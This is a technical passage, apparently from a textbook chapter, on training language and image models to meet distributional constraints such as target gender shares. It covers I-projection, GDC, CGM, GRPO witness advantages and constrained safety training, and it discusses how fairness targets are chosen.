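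A moment constraint requiring that half of all biographies be of women doesn't determine the mix within each set a user sees. Suppose an app shows four biographies at a time. If the draws are independent, all four are of the same gender 12.5% of the time (1/16 for women plus 1/16 for men), and only 37.5% of sets contain two of each. The constraint is also satisfied if the app always shows two women and two men in random order, or if it tosses a coin to show either four women or four men.

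*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) shows that the distinction between a finite batch and the long-run distribution matters for entropy but not for the average of a feature. For example, the expected share of women in a set of four biographies is the share in the population. By contrast, gender has an entropy of 0.69 nats at a 50% share, but the entropy within a set of four independent draws averages only 0.54. The paper proves that the loss from optimising the long-run quantity instead of the batch quantity shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of trials. The loss can still be large for a robot that trains in simulation and then acts once in the real world.

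If one response contains all four biographies, the developer can constrain the set as a whole. If the base model draws each biography independently with a 7.4% share of women, the I-projection to a 50% share has a KL divergence of 2.59 nats from the base model for the four together. Also ruling out sets of all women or all men raises the divergence to 2.72 nats, and requiring exactly two of each raises it to 3.57. If four people each ask for one biography, the system can't control the makeup of the set unless it shares information between their requests. Without that sharing, the draws are independent, and the chance of getting all women or all men is at least 12.5%, whatever the share of women.

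## Training a model to meet the constraints

The exponential tilt gives each finished text a relative weight equal to its probability under the base model times exp(λ·φ(x)). For a target of 50% women, the exponential factor is 12.5 for each biography of a woman. But a language model generates one token at a time, and the tilt doesn't directly give the probability of the next token.

That probability depends on everything that might follow. Calculating it would mean multiplying the base model's probability for a token by the average of exp(λ·φ(x)) over all continuations after the token, then dividing by the same average taken before the token was added. At the start of a biography, the average is 0.074 × 12.5 + 0.926 ≈ 1.85. Suppose 95% of texts that begin with "Maria" are about women, as are 1% of those that begin with "John". The averages after these tokens are then 11.9 and 1.1, so "Maria"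 should become 6.4 times as likely as before and "John" 0.6 times as likely. Estimating these averages at every token would take far too many samples, so developers train a network to produce the right probabilities directly.

Discarding some of the base model's drafts can meet a single mild constraint without training. A program could keep every woman's biography that the base model writes and each man's with probability 1/12.5, or 8%. It would keep about one draft in seven, and those texts would be exact draws from the I-projection. The number of drafts needed grows quickly with the number of constraints. With ten independent features that each have to rise from 7.4% to 50%, the program would keep only about one draft in 200 million. Training takes more compute at the start, but as Smith and colleagues point out, sampling from the trained model then takes no more compute than sampling from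 the base model.

### Training on weighted samples

The method that Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2020, Generation with Distributional Control, has two stages. The first takes the base model, the features and their targets, and returns the multipliers. It starts with a large batch of texts x₁, …, x_N from the base model. For any λ, the average of the features under the tilted model is approximately

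Σⱼ exp(λ·φ(xⱼ))·φ(xⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(λ·φ(xⱼ)).

This is self-normalised importance sampling, which weights texts sampled from one distribution to estimate averages under another. If 74 of 1,000 sampled biographies are of women, the estimated share is 74·exp(λ) / (74·exp(λ) + 926). The same texts can be reused for every λ, so a program can adjust λ until the estimate is close to the target. Khalifa and colleagues stopped when the squared distance from the targets fell below 0.01. With a single target of 50%, that rule would accept any estimate between 40% and 60%.

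Batch size also limits accuracy. Smith and colleagues derive the large-sample standard error of the multiplier for a 0-or-1 feature, which is about 1/√(N·s(1 − s)) for N texts and a base share of s. For the biographies, the standard error with 1,000 texts is 0.12, which moves the final share by about three percentage points. For a feature that occurs once in 10,000 texts, the standard error is still 0.32 with 100,000 texts, which moves the final share by about eight points when the target is 50%.

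The second stage takes the multipliers and returns a trained network. Let p be the I-projection and π the distribution of the network in training. The aim is to minimise D(p‖π), which means maximising the average of log π(x) over texts from p. Nobody can draw texts from p, so the algorithm draws them from a proposal distribution g and weights them:

E_p[∇log π(x)] = E_g[(p(x)/g(x))·∇log π(x)].

Here ∇log π(x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of x fastest. The program can compute p(x) only up to the constant Z, but Z scales every weight equally, so omitting it has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

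At first the proposal is the base model, so the weight of each text is exp(λ·φ(x)). Training then amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own biographies, with each woman's biography weighted 12.5 times as much as a man's. In a batch of 1,000, the 74 texts about women have almost the same total weight as the 926 about men.

From time to time, the program estimates whether the network is closer to p than the proposal is. If so, the network becomes the new proposal, which is why the algorithm is called KL-adaptive distributional policy gradient. Once 40% of the proposal's biographies are about women, a woman's biography counts only 1.5 times as much as a man's, and the updates become less noisy. Replacing the proposal matters most for rare features. If every text must contain "Wikileaks", only about one in 12,500 of the base model's texts has a nonzero weight, and the network learns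 nothing from the rest.

### Correcting what training leaves

Training rarely reaches the I-projection exactly. A later method from the same research group corrects some of the remaining error by discarding some of the trained network's drafts. Ordinary rejection sampling needs an upper bound on p(x)/g(x), and nobody knows one for a neural network. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, let the user choose a cutoff instead. The program accepts each draft with probability p(x)/g(x) divided by the cutoff, capped at one.

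Suppose a trained network writes about women 40% of the time and is otherwise right. The ratio p(x)/g(x) is 1.25 for women and 0.83 for men. With a cutoff of 1.25, the program keeps 80% of the drafts, and half of those are about women. With a cutoff of 1, it keeps 90%, and 44% of those are about women.

Eikema and colleagues prove that the error shrinks to zero as the cutoff grows, if the proposal can produce every text the target can. They can also estimate the error and the acceptance rate from samples. In one test, the target and the proposal were Poisson distributions with means of 11 and 10. Ordinary rejection sampling is impossible in this case because the ratio of the target's probabilities to the proposal's has no upper limit, but their method brought the error below 0.0001 while accepting a quarter of the draws. The method needs extra computation every time the model is used, because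 it generates drafts that it then discards.

### Using the multipliers as a reward

Smith and colleagues offer two algorithms, both called CGM, short for "calibrating generative models". Both work with any model that can draw samples and compute their probabilities. The features don't have to be differentiable, so a classifier or another language model can compute them.

CGM-reward also begins with N texts from the base model. It finds the λ that maximises

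λ·μ − log[(1/N)·Σₙ exp(λ·φ(xₙ))],

which is the dual function with an average over samples in place of the average over all texts. It then trains the network to minimise

D(π‖p_λ) = D(π‖a) − E_π[λ·φ(x)] + log Z(λ).

The last term doesn't depend on the network. Optimising the other two is KL-regularised reward maximisation, with reward λ·φ(x) and β = 1, so any software for training with rewards can do it.

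At each step, the program draws M texts from the current network and computes log(π(x)/a(x)) − λ·φ(x) for each. From each text's value it subtracts the average value of the other M − 1 texts. The update then makes texts with a positive result less likely and texts with a negative result more likely. Subtracting the average reduces noise, and it doesn't change the expected update because the texts are drawn independently.

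Khalifa and colleagues measure the divergence in the opposite direction, as D(p‖π). This is large if the network rarely produces texts that the I-projection often produces, while D(π‖p) is large if the network often produces texts that the I-projection rarely does. Both have the same optimum if the network can represent the I-projection. If it can't, it may reach a lower D(π‖p) by producing mostly a few texts that are common under the I-projection, as Dymetman's three-symbol model did.

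CGM-reward has another weakness in its first step, the maximisation, which has a finite answer only if reweighting the sampled texts can meet all the targets, and could still meet them if their values changed slightly in any direction. If the only target is the share of biographies about women, the sample needs just one biography of a woman and one of a man. With many targets, the condition is hard to meet. Suppose 50 independent features each occur in half of all texts, and each should occur in 80%. The reweighted texts must then average 40 features each, so some must have at least 40. Only about one text in 84,000 has that many, so a sample of 100,000 would contain about one, which is not enough to bring all 50 features to 80%.

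### Penalising the miss

CGM-relax avoids estimating λ. It trains the network to minimise

‖E_π[φ(x)] − μ‖² + κ·D(π‖a),

where κ is a positive weight that the developer chooses. The first term is the squared distance between the current averages and their targets.

Estimating that term from the average φ̄ of a batch of M texts overstates it on average, because a batch misses the target partly by chance. The expected squared gap between φ̄ and the target is the true squared gap plus the variance of φ divided by M. Training on the uncorrected estimate would therefore also reward low variance. With a target of 80% and batches of ten, a model would score best at 83%, because outputs vary less there than at 80%.

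Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of the extra part:

‖φ̄ − μ‖² − (1/(M(M − 1)))·Σₘ ‖φ(xₘ) − φ̄‖².

Suppose a batch of ten biographies contains six of women and the target is 50%. The squared difference from the target is 0.01, and subtracting the correction for sampling noise, 0.027, gives an estimate of −0.017. The true squared distance can't be negative, but the estimates average out to it over many batches, which is what stochastic gradient descent requires.

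The gradient of the squared miss shows how CGM-relax relates to a reward. At any moment, the network moves as if it were training on the reward λ·φ(x) with β = 1 and a multiplier of

λ = (2/κ)·(μ − E_π[φ(x)]).

With κ = 0.01, the biography model starts 42.6 points short of its target, so the multiplier is 85. The multiplier falls as the gap closes. If it reached zero, the model would drift back towards the base, so training settles where the remaining gap produces just enough reward to prevent that drift.

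| Weight κ | Final multiplier λ | Final share of women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 14.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.10 | 39.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.48 | 48.8% |
| 0.001 | 2.52 | 49.9% |

These shares assume a network that can represent any distribution. Smith and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks in proportion to κ for targets with a finite multiplier and no redundant features. They also prove that if the targets are impossible, the averages come as close to them as they can under any distribution at a finite divergence from the base model. In that case, there are no finite multipliers for CGM-reward to use.

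A tiny κ makes the KL term so weak that noise in the estimated gap can outweigh it, and the network may change in ways that none of the constraints require. Developers therefore have to try several values of κ. When computing time is short, Smith and colleagues recommend trying CGM-reward first, because it has no κ to search over, and turning to CGM-relax if the result isn't good enough.

### How the two algorithms do in simulation

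Smith and colleagues tested both algorithms on a small diffusion model, which turns random noise into an output through many small steps. They chose a model whose I-projection they could calculate exactly. In the easiest test, the model's outputs fell into two equally common clusters, and the target was to have 80% of outputs in one of them. Both algorithms came very close to the I-projection.

Rare outputs were harder to constrain. The task was to halve the share of a rare cluster of outputs, using batches of 100 samples. When the cluster made up 1 in 100 of the base model's outputs, both algorithms removed 80 to 90% of the error. At 1 in 1,000 they removed about half, even though about nine in ten batches contained no example of the cluster. Below that they did worse. Smith and colleagues suspect that larger batches would help. CGM-relax also moved further from the base model than necessary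 when the cluster's share was below 1 in 10.

Making a rare output common was easier than suppressing an output. Both algorithms could raise a cluster's frequency from 0.1% to 80% with high accuracy. Raising the frequency is probably easier because each successful step puts more examples of the output in the next batch, whereas suppressing an output removes the examples that training needs. The algorithms are therefore likely to be less useful for making a rare harmful output even rarer.

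The third test varied the number of constraints. The model had k independent coordinates, each positive half the time, and the target for each was 80%. CGM-reward did well with fewer than ten constraints. Beyond 30, there was usually no solution for λ, even with 100,000 samples. CGM-relax removed most of the error with as many as 1,000 constraints and batches of 10,000.

To do this, CGM-relax moved noticeably further from the base model than the I-projection, and the extra divergence grew in proportion to the number of constraints. The I-projection is 0.19 nats from the base model for each constraint, or 193 nats for 1,000 of them. CGM-relax still did better than CGM-reward when Smith and colleagues gave CGM-reward the exact multipliers, so bad estimates of λ are not CGM-reward's only problem with many constraints.

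The same difficulty appeared with real models. Smith and colleagues had to cut the number of constraints from 99 to 15 to make the search for λ feasible with 2,500 samples from the protein models.

### One score for a whole group

Some developers would rather keep their existing reinforcement learning software and change only the reward. GRPO looks well suited to requirements on a distribution, because it already draws a group of answers to each prompt. It gives each answer a reward and subtracts the group's average to get the answer's advantage. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

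The model learns nothing from the natural approach of scoring a whole group of answers and giving each answer that score. Suppose a prompt asks for a fair coin flip, and a program scores 64 answers by how close their share of heads is to 50%. If all 64 answers get that score, the average reward is the same number. Each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus that average, is then zero whether the group was good or bad. In a ten-step trial by Arabi and colleagues, the gradient was exactly zero at every step.

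They tried to fix this by drawing 256 answers, splitting them into four subgroups of 64 and comparing the subgroups' scores. The advantages were no longer zero, but training still failed on the 64 training targets outside the Zipf family, which has many rare outcomes. The median error, measured as total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities), started and ended at 0.55.

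Arabi and colleagues prove that the repaired score is biased, because it measures the error in a sample of 64 draws rather than the error in the model's probabilities. For the coin that should show heads 0.5% of the time, a model that never outputs heads always has an error of 0.005. A model with exactly the right probability outputs heads at least once in 27% of groups, and one head in 64 draws is a rate of 1.6%, about three times the target rate. This model's expected error is 0.0073, so it scores worse on average than the model that never outputs heads.

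This bias matters mostly when the model is already near the target, so it probably doesn't explain why training never got the model close. A better explanation is that the signal is coarse. All 64 answers in a subgroup share one number, so an answer that made the mix worse still gets credit whenever the other 63 made up for it.

### Credit for each answer

Arabi and colleagues solve the problem by comparing each answer with the rest of its group. If q(x) is the target probability of outcome x, answer i gets the reward

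Aᵢ = 2·(q(xᵢ) − the share of the other G − 1 answers that equal xᵢ).

They call this the witness advantage, after the "witness function" that shows where two distributions differ. It is positive for an outcome that is too rare among the other answers and negative for one that is too common.

Suppose a prompt describes an urn with 50% red balls, 30% blue and 20% green, and asks for one draw. The model answers six times, giving three reds, a blue, a green and one answer that names no colour. For each red answer, two of the other five are red, so the reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2. No other answer matches the blue one, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. The green one likewise gets 2 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.4. The invalid answer has a target of zero and no match among the others, so it gets 0. GRPO then subtracts the average, 0.267, from each reward.

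| Answer | Target | Share among the other five | Reward | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (three times) | 50% | 40% | 0.2 | −0.067 |
| Blue | 30% | 0% | 0.6 | +0.333 |
| Green | 20% | 0% | 0.4 | +0.133 |
| Invalid | 0% | 0% | 0 | −0.267 |

Blue gets the largest push, since its one appearance in six is furthest below its target, and the invalid answer becomes less likely.

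A short calculation shows why this works on average. Given answer i, the others are independent draws from the model, so their share of outcome x averages π(x). The expected reward for outcome x is therefore 2(q(x) − π(x)). An outcome appears with probability π(x), and π(x)·∇log π(x) = ∇π(x), so the expected update is

Σ 2·(q(x) − π(x))·∇π(x) = −∇ Σ (π(x) − q(x))².

Training uses steepest descent to reduce the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the targets, summed over all outcomes. This distance is zero only when the probabilities equal the targets.

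Leaving out the answer itself is important because an answer always matches itself, and counting that match pushes the model towards fewer outcomes. Subtracting the group's average brings back a weaker form of this push, because the average depends on every answer in the group. In a group of two, the shares cancel and training favours the single most likely outcome. Arabi and colleagues used groups of 64, for which the optimum is within 0.016 of the target. That error is small for most purposes, but for the coin with 0.5% heads, a model at the optimum never produces heads.

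The size of the reward matters as well as its sign. If the reward is only +1 or −1, an outcome with a target of 0.1% gains probability as long as the other 63 answers usually don't contain it. Its probability therefore rises to about 1.1%, eleven times its target. On the Zipf targets, the median error ended at 0.60 with the sign alone and 0.10 with the full witness advantage.

The witness advantage is closely related to CGM-relax. If each possible outcome has its own 0-or-1 feature, the squared miss in CGM-relax is the squared distance above, and leaving out the answer itself serves the same purpose as the bias correction. Arabi and colleagues also keep a KL penalty, with weight 0.02. Their version needs a finite list of outcomes and a target for each, so it suits coin flips and survey answers better than biographies, where most of the text should stay as the base model would write it.

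### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Developers can also correct the multiplier as training goes on. They train the network for the current λ, measure the average of the feature, and change λ by a step size η times the gap:

λ ← λ + η·(μ − E_π[φ(x)]).

This is gradient ascent on the dual function. With η = 5 and full training at each stage, the biography model's multiplier would go from 0 to 2.13, 2.62, 2.50 and 2.53, and its share of women would go from 7.4% to 40%, 52%, 49% and 50%. With η = 12, the share would keep jumping between about 7% and 93%. When a constraint sets a minimum, the program also keeps λ from falling below zero.

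In CGM-relax the multiplier is proportional to the current gap, whereas here it adds up all the past gaps. In a thermostat, proportional control settles a little short of the target. Control that adds up past errors can remove the gap completely, but it can also overshoot and oscillate.

Full training at each stage takes a lot of compute, so Safe RLHF and similar methods update the network and the multiplier λ at the same time. The network lags behind the multiplier, so λ keeps rising while the constraint is still violated, and it is too large by the time the model complies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that such methods often fail to converge, and they return to alternating stages. They maximise a helpfulness reward minus a KL penalty, subject to the average safety score rising by at least a set amount. At each stage,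 they generate 64 answers to each of 600 prompts, update λ from the average safety score, and train the network for one pass over the data.

### Convex in the distribution, not in the parameters

This problem is as well behaved as the I-projection when it is solved over distributions. If some distribution meets the limits with room to spare, the best multiplier directly gives the best distribution. But developers can only set the network's parameters, and the probabilities depend on those in a complicated way.

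Even in a network with only two parameters, u and v, the parameters that meet a constraint can form a non-convex set when the distributions that meet it form a convex one. Suppose the log-odds that the network writes about a woman are −2.53 + u·v. At u = v = 0 it matches the base model, with 7.4% women. It reaches the target of 50% when u·v = 2.53, which gives two separate curves, one through u = v = 1.59 and the other through u = v = −1.59. Halfway between those two points is u = v = 0, where the network is back to 7.4% and no longer meets the constraint.

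The search for the multiplier is still convex, because for each λ the dual problem uses the best score that any setting of the parameters can reach. However, recovering a good model from the best multiplier can fail. In the earlier example of minimising cos x with a limit on sin x, the best multiplier is 1, where the two ends of the interval tie for best and neither is the solution.

Zhang and colleagues show that such failures are limited if the network is flexible enough. Let ν measure the network's error in imitating an arbitrary distribution, with ν = 0 if it can do so perfectly. They prove that the gap between the best values of the dual and original problems is at most proportional to ν. The difference between the average safety scores of the trained model and the ideal distribution is at most proportional to √ν, so reducing ν by a factor of 100 makes this second bound ten times tighter.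 Both bounds assume that training finds the best parameters for each multiplier, which is hard to guarantee for a large network, and nobody knows ν for a real language model.

Their theory gives bounds of the same order for a "one-shot" method, which takes less computation because it computes the multiplier once from the base model's samples and then trains once. Repeated updates did better in experiments. When Zhang and colleagues set targets of 3 to 9 points for the average improvement in a seven-billion-parameter model's safety score, the one-shot method tended to fall short of the lower targets and overshoot the higher ones, while repeated updates stayed closer to all of them. A multiplier computed for an ideal distribution can be wrong for the network trained with it, and measuring the network's own outputs gives the developer a chance to correct it.

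## Fairness as a constraint on group shares

Gender and occupation were among the first subjects used to test moment constraints on language models, and researchers still use them often. Trained models can now come close to a target share when the answer is a single word, but this is harder in stories. A model that meets a target for one group can still have a large gap within a smaller group. The mathematics also doesn't determine what the share should be.

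### Biographies that stopped short of half

Khalifa and colleagues trained their GPT-2 biography model towards 50% women, and the share rose from 7.4% to 36.7%. Training multiplied the odds of a woman's biography by about 7, whereas the I-projection requires a factor of 12.5. Their stopping rule for the multiplier, which accepts estimates as low as 40%, may explain part of the shortfall, but the network probably also did not fully match the tilted model it was trained to imitate.

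A second run had targets for four professions at once. Science rose from 1.5% to 20.1% and art from 10.9% to 31.6%, against targets of 40% each. Business and sports ended at 10.2% and 11.9%, close to their targets of 10% each. The four targets add up to 100%, so to meet them the model would have had to stop writing about people in any other profession, unless some biographies counted towards two. The final shares added up to 74%.

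Four more runs required every biography to be about one profession and half of them to be about women.

| Required profession | Biographies about that profession | Biographies of women |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The results for science were the worst in both respects. Only 1.2% of the base model's biographies were about scientists, so the algorithm had few examples to learn from at the start.

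### A separate target for each profession

Smith and colleagues found that only 18% of lawyers were women in children's stories written by a much larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. They first asked the model for male and female characters with roughly equal probability. This reduced the imbalance across professions but left much of it in place.

They then trained the model on eight professions, requiring parity in each and using 64 stories per profession in every batch. They measured imbalance as the difference between the numbers of male and female characters divided by their sum, which is 0 for an even split and 1 if every character has the same gender. CGM-relax left less than a third as much imbalance as the method of Khalifa and colleagues, but moved further from the base model. CGM-reward did only slightly better than the older method, at the same distance from the base model. The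 stories showed no obvious loss of quality.

Smith and colleagues also tested six professions that they had left out of training. Four became significantly more balanced, but two became less balanced. A profession can become less balanced if the network learns to raise the share of women in every profession instead of balancing each one. Raising the share of women among lawyers from 18% to 50% multiplies the odds by 4.6. If the network made the same change to a profession that was already balanced, women would make up 82% of it. Developers therefore can't assume that parity in the professions used for training will carry over to others.

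### Short answers and whole stories

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tested four small language models on 39 British and American occupations. In one task, they directly asked the model for the gender of someone in a given occupation, 100 times per occupation. The target was either an even split or the gender shares in official workforce statistics. With their method, the model first produces a special token that stands for a gender, then answers. One part of the training moves the probabilities of these tokens towards the target, and another teaches the model to match its answer to the token.

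Before training, the share of women missed parity by 25 to 36 percentage points on average, depending on the model and country. Afterwards, it missed by 5 to 10 points. Even a perfect model would appear to miss by about 4 points, because 100 answers rarely split exactly in half. Ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset with equal numbers of women and men did about as well, missing by 5 to 9 points. But with workforce targets, the new method usually missed by less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

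Stating the target in the prompt was unreliable. In five of the eight comparisons with parity, it increased the gap between the output and the target, probably because the model answers each request separately and has no record of how often it has already output "woman".

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, failed in all eight runs with a target of parity. In each run, the model gave the same gender every time it was asked about an occupation. Jiang and colleagues explain that such methods push a model towards a single best response.

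The mathematics supports this explanation for workforce targets. Women are 21% of American software developers, so a man is the preferred answer in 79 of every 100 pairs. The DPO loss is smallest when training multiplies the odds of answering "woman" by (21/79)^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a common setting, that factor is about two in a million, and the DPO model in the experiment never said that a software developer was a woman. When the target is parity, the factor is 1, so the loss is smallest when the starting model's odds don't change. The collapse in the parity runs must therefore have come from the training process.

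In a second task, the models wrote stories about a day in the life of someone in each occupation. The new method changed the average deviation from parity by at most about one point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer texts. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Smith and colleagues reduced the imbalance in stories of up to 200 tokens by scoring the character's gender in the finished story during training. Jiang and colleagues instead applied the target to the opening token and used a separate loss to keep the rest of the story consistent with it. This difference in training may matter more than length.

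### How an overall target can hide a gap

Suppose a biography model writes about female scientists 5% of the time, male scientists 35%, other women 25% and other men 35%. Women are 30% of its subjects, and a developer projects the model onto the constraint that they be 50%. The I-projection multiplies the probability of every woman's biography by 5/3 and that of every man's by 5/7. Women are then half of all subjects but only a quarter of the scientists.

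| | Base model | 50% women | Also 50% women among scientists | Also 40% scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female scientists | 5% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 20% |
| Male scientists | 35% | 25% | 15.5% | 20% |
| Other women | 25% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 30% |
| Other men | 35% | 25% | 34.5% | 30% |
| Women among scientists | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Divergence from base (nats) | 0 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.174 |

The overall target doubles the share of women among scientists, but most of the added women are in other fields, where the base model already wrote about women more often. A second constraint closes the gap but also reduces the share of scientists from 40% to 31%. A third constraint keeps that share at 40%. Each constraint rules out some distributions, so adding one can never reduce the divergence. The divergence here is small, but it nearly doubles when the developer adds the constraint on scientists.

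In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an extreme example for classifiers that make decisions about people. In a population split evenly by race and gender, a classifier accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but rejects every Black woman and every white man. They call this "fairness gerrymandering". According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a follow-up study in 2019 found that common fairness methods often met their targets for single attributes but violated them badly for combinations of attributes.

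An image-generation experiment shows the same problem. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) retrained Stable Diffusion on prompts for 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. At each training step, a classifier labels the faces in a batch of images. The algorithm then assigns each image a target class so that the batch would match the target shares with as little change as possible.

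| Trained for balance in | Gap between genders | Average gap between racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 67 points | 42 points |
| Gender | 23 points | 44 points |
| Race | 74 points | 12 points |
| Both and their combinations | 16 points | 9 points |

Training for gender alone did not reduce the racial gap, and training for race alone slightly widened the gender gap. Only training for both together reduced both gaps, but it also changed the images more. On one measure, similarity to the original model's images was 0.77 after training for gender, 0.73 for race and 0.67 for both.

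The share of people over 39 among the model's faces fell from 20.2% to 14.7% after training to balance gender and race. When Shen and colleagues added a target of 25% for this age group, the share rose to 24.8%, and gender and race stayed as balanced as before. They applied the age target within each combination of gender and race, because the model could otherwise have met it by making the white women young and the Black men old.

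Developers can't extend this approach to every combination of attributes, because the number of combinations grows too fast. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, so an average combination would appear in about one output in a thousand, and many training batches would contain no example of it. It also wouldn't make sense to require equal rates for every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that one such group is exactly the people a classifier got wrong, and any imperfect classifier treats that group badly.

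Kearns and colleagues propose choosing a rich but limited class of groups and searching it for violations. An auditor looks for a rule that predicts from people's attributes whom the classifier accepts. A rule that does this better than chance describes a group with an unusual acceptance rate. They prove that the search is intractable in the worst case, even for simple classes of rules. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms can often do it. On a dataset about communities and crime, they used such algorithms to train classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across groups defined by 18 attributes. Their definition of fairness multiplies the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, so it permits large gaps for very small groups.

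### Equal rates and similar treatment

Applicants already have their attributes when they reach a classifier, so the groups are fixed and many fairness requirements are linear. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) collect the groups' acceptance and error rates in a list μ and write the requirements as Mμ ≤ c, where the matrix M specifies which rates to compare and c sets how large the differences may be.

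Demographic parity requires every group to have the same acceptance rate. Under a related guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. In lending, equalized odds instead requires the approval rate among people who would repay to be the same in every group, and the approval rate among people who would default to be the same in every group.

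Some fairness requirements don't fit this form. For instance, a bank might want the same share of borrowers in each group to repay. The classifier decides who becomes a borrower, and therefore who is counted in the repayment rate. Agarwal and colleagues exclude such conditions.

Their algorithm turns the constraints into scores for single decisions, much as a multiplier turns a target for women's biographies into a reward. Suppose two groups are of equal size, a wrong decision has a penalty of 1, and the gap in acceptance rates has a multiplier of 0.1. Accepting someone from the group with the lower rate then lowers the total penalty by 0.2, while accepting someone from the other group raises it by 0.2. The algorithm trains a classifier with these penalties, updates the multipliers and repeats. For each decision, the final system picks one of these classifiers at random. This can give a better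 trade-off between accuracy and fairness than any single classifier.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different kind of standard in 2012, individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. Someone must first choose a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two people, x and y, are for the task at hand. In a yes-or-no decision, their chances of acceptance may differ by at most d(x, y). Each pair of people gives one such limit, so 1,000 applicants give 499,500. The difficult part is agreeing on the distance, because people who disagree about what is fair are likely to disagree about who is similar.

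Demographic parity doesn't protect individuals. Suppose an employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants, interviews all the men and hires the best 30, and chooses 30 women by lottery. The equal hiring rates satisfy demographic parity, but an excellent woman has a 30% chance of a job that an equally good man is certain to get. Individual fairness forbids this if its similarity measure treats equally good applicants as close. Equalized odds also forbids it, because qualified women are less likely to be hired than qualified men. Demographic parity's second flaw is that it rules out even a perfect classifier if the groups have different proportions of qualified people.

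Individual fairness doesn't guarantee similar outcomes across groups. Suppose the distance depends only on years of experience, and women have fewer on average because employers turned them away in the past. An employer could hire 60% of the men and 20% of the women while treating people with the same experience identically. This would satisfy individual fairness but violate a requirement that men and women be hired at similar rates.

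Generative models need limits on group shares for some prompts and equal treatment of individuals for others. If someone asks for a story about a nurse, there is no real applicant to treat unfairly, so the constraint applies to how often the nurse is a woman. If someone asks for a job reference for Maria or for John, who have the same record, the prompt has already fixed the gender, and the model should recommend each of them equally often. A model could meet a target of 50% women among fictional nurses and still write weaker references for Maria than for John.

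### Who decides the share

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six recent language models 30 times to create a character who is a chief executive in the United States. The share of women among the characters ranged from 77% to 100% across the models. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of residents.

Image models can also show too few women. Women are 82% of American social workers, but *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that they appeared in only 22% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of social workers. The same model showed women in 17% of its pictures of teachers, compared with 74% in the workforce. A general push towards more women would improve the pictures of social workers but make those of chief executives more lopsided. A target of 50% would improve both, although it would still underrepresent women among social workers.

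The usual argument for workforce shares is that they are accurate. Jiang and colleagues note that real-world frequencies matter in applications such as medical diagnosis, but warn that copying them can reinforce existing inequalities. Zheng and colleagues argue that accuracy can't justify workforce shares for fiction, because an invented chief executive has no true gender. Workforce shares also reflect past education, hiring and discrimination. A developer who adopts them as a target needs a further reason, such as a user's wish to simulate the workforce.

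Zheng and colleagues propose that group shares should by default match the population of the place named in the prompt, with every resident counting equally. They present this as a premise that others may reject. One reason to reject it is that small groups would rarely appear, since a group that makes up 1% of residents would supply one character in a hundred. A developer could instead set a minimum share for each group, but would then have to choose the groups and the minimum, and decide which other groups should appear less often.

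The choice between population shares and equal shares as the target matters little for gender, where the two are almost the same, but much more for race, religion and sexual orientation. Zheng and colleagues compared the same model outputs first with population shares and then with equal shares for every category. Depending on the model and on how large a gap they tolerated, between 13% and 40% of the comparisons changed from acceptable to unacceptable or the reverse.

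Equal shares also depend on the choice of categories. Shen and colleagues combined White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces into one category because their classifiers struggled to tell some groups apart, so a technical limitation affected what counted as fair. As one of four categories, the combined group had a target of 25%. Equal shares across the seven narrower categories they list would have given it 43%.

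Users can sometimes set the target themselves, which is a good reason to let them override a default. A teacher who asks for 30 stories, for example, could request that half be about girls. But someone who asks for one story won't see the overall share, so the developer still has to choose a default. That default is easier to defend if the developer publishes the target, the groups it covers and the reason for it. People who disagree can then argue about the number, which they can't easily do with a general instruction to be more diverse.

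### When the request should override the target

In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people because of pictures that included people of colour as German soldiers from 1943. A default share for each group makes sense only when the request doesn't determine which groups should appear, so the target has to depend on the prompt.

| Request | Reasonable target for women |
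|---|---|
| A biography of Napoleon | 0%, because the request names a man |
| German infantry in 1943 | The historical share, which is close to zero |
| A realistic sample of US chief executives today | 33%, because the user asks about the workforce |
| A story about a chief executive | The developer's default, such as 50% |

The system must then classify the request, and misclassifying it can matter more than a small error in the share. Applying a 50% target to the wartime soldiers is a much worse error than reaching only 45% for the fictional executives. Some requests, such as "a medieval knight", are ambiguous. The user may want a history illustration or a character for a fantasy game, and the system could ask which.

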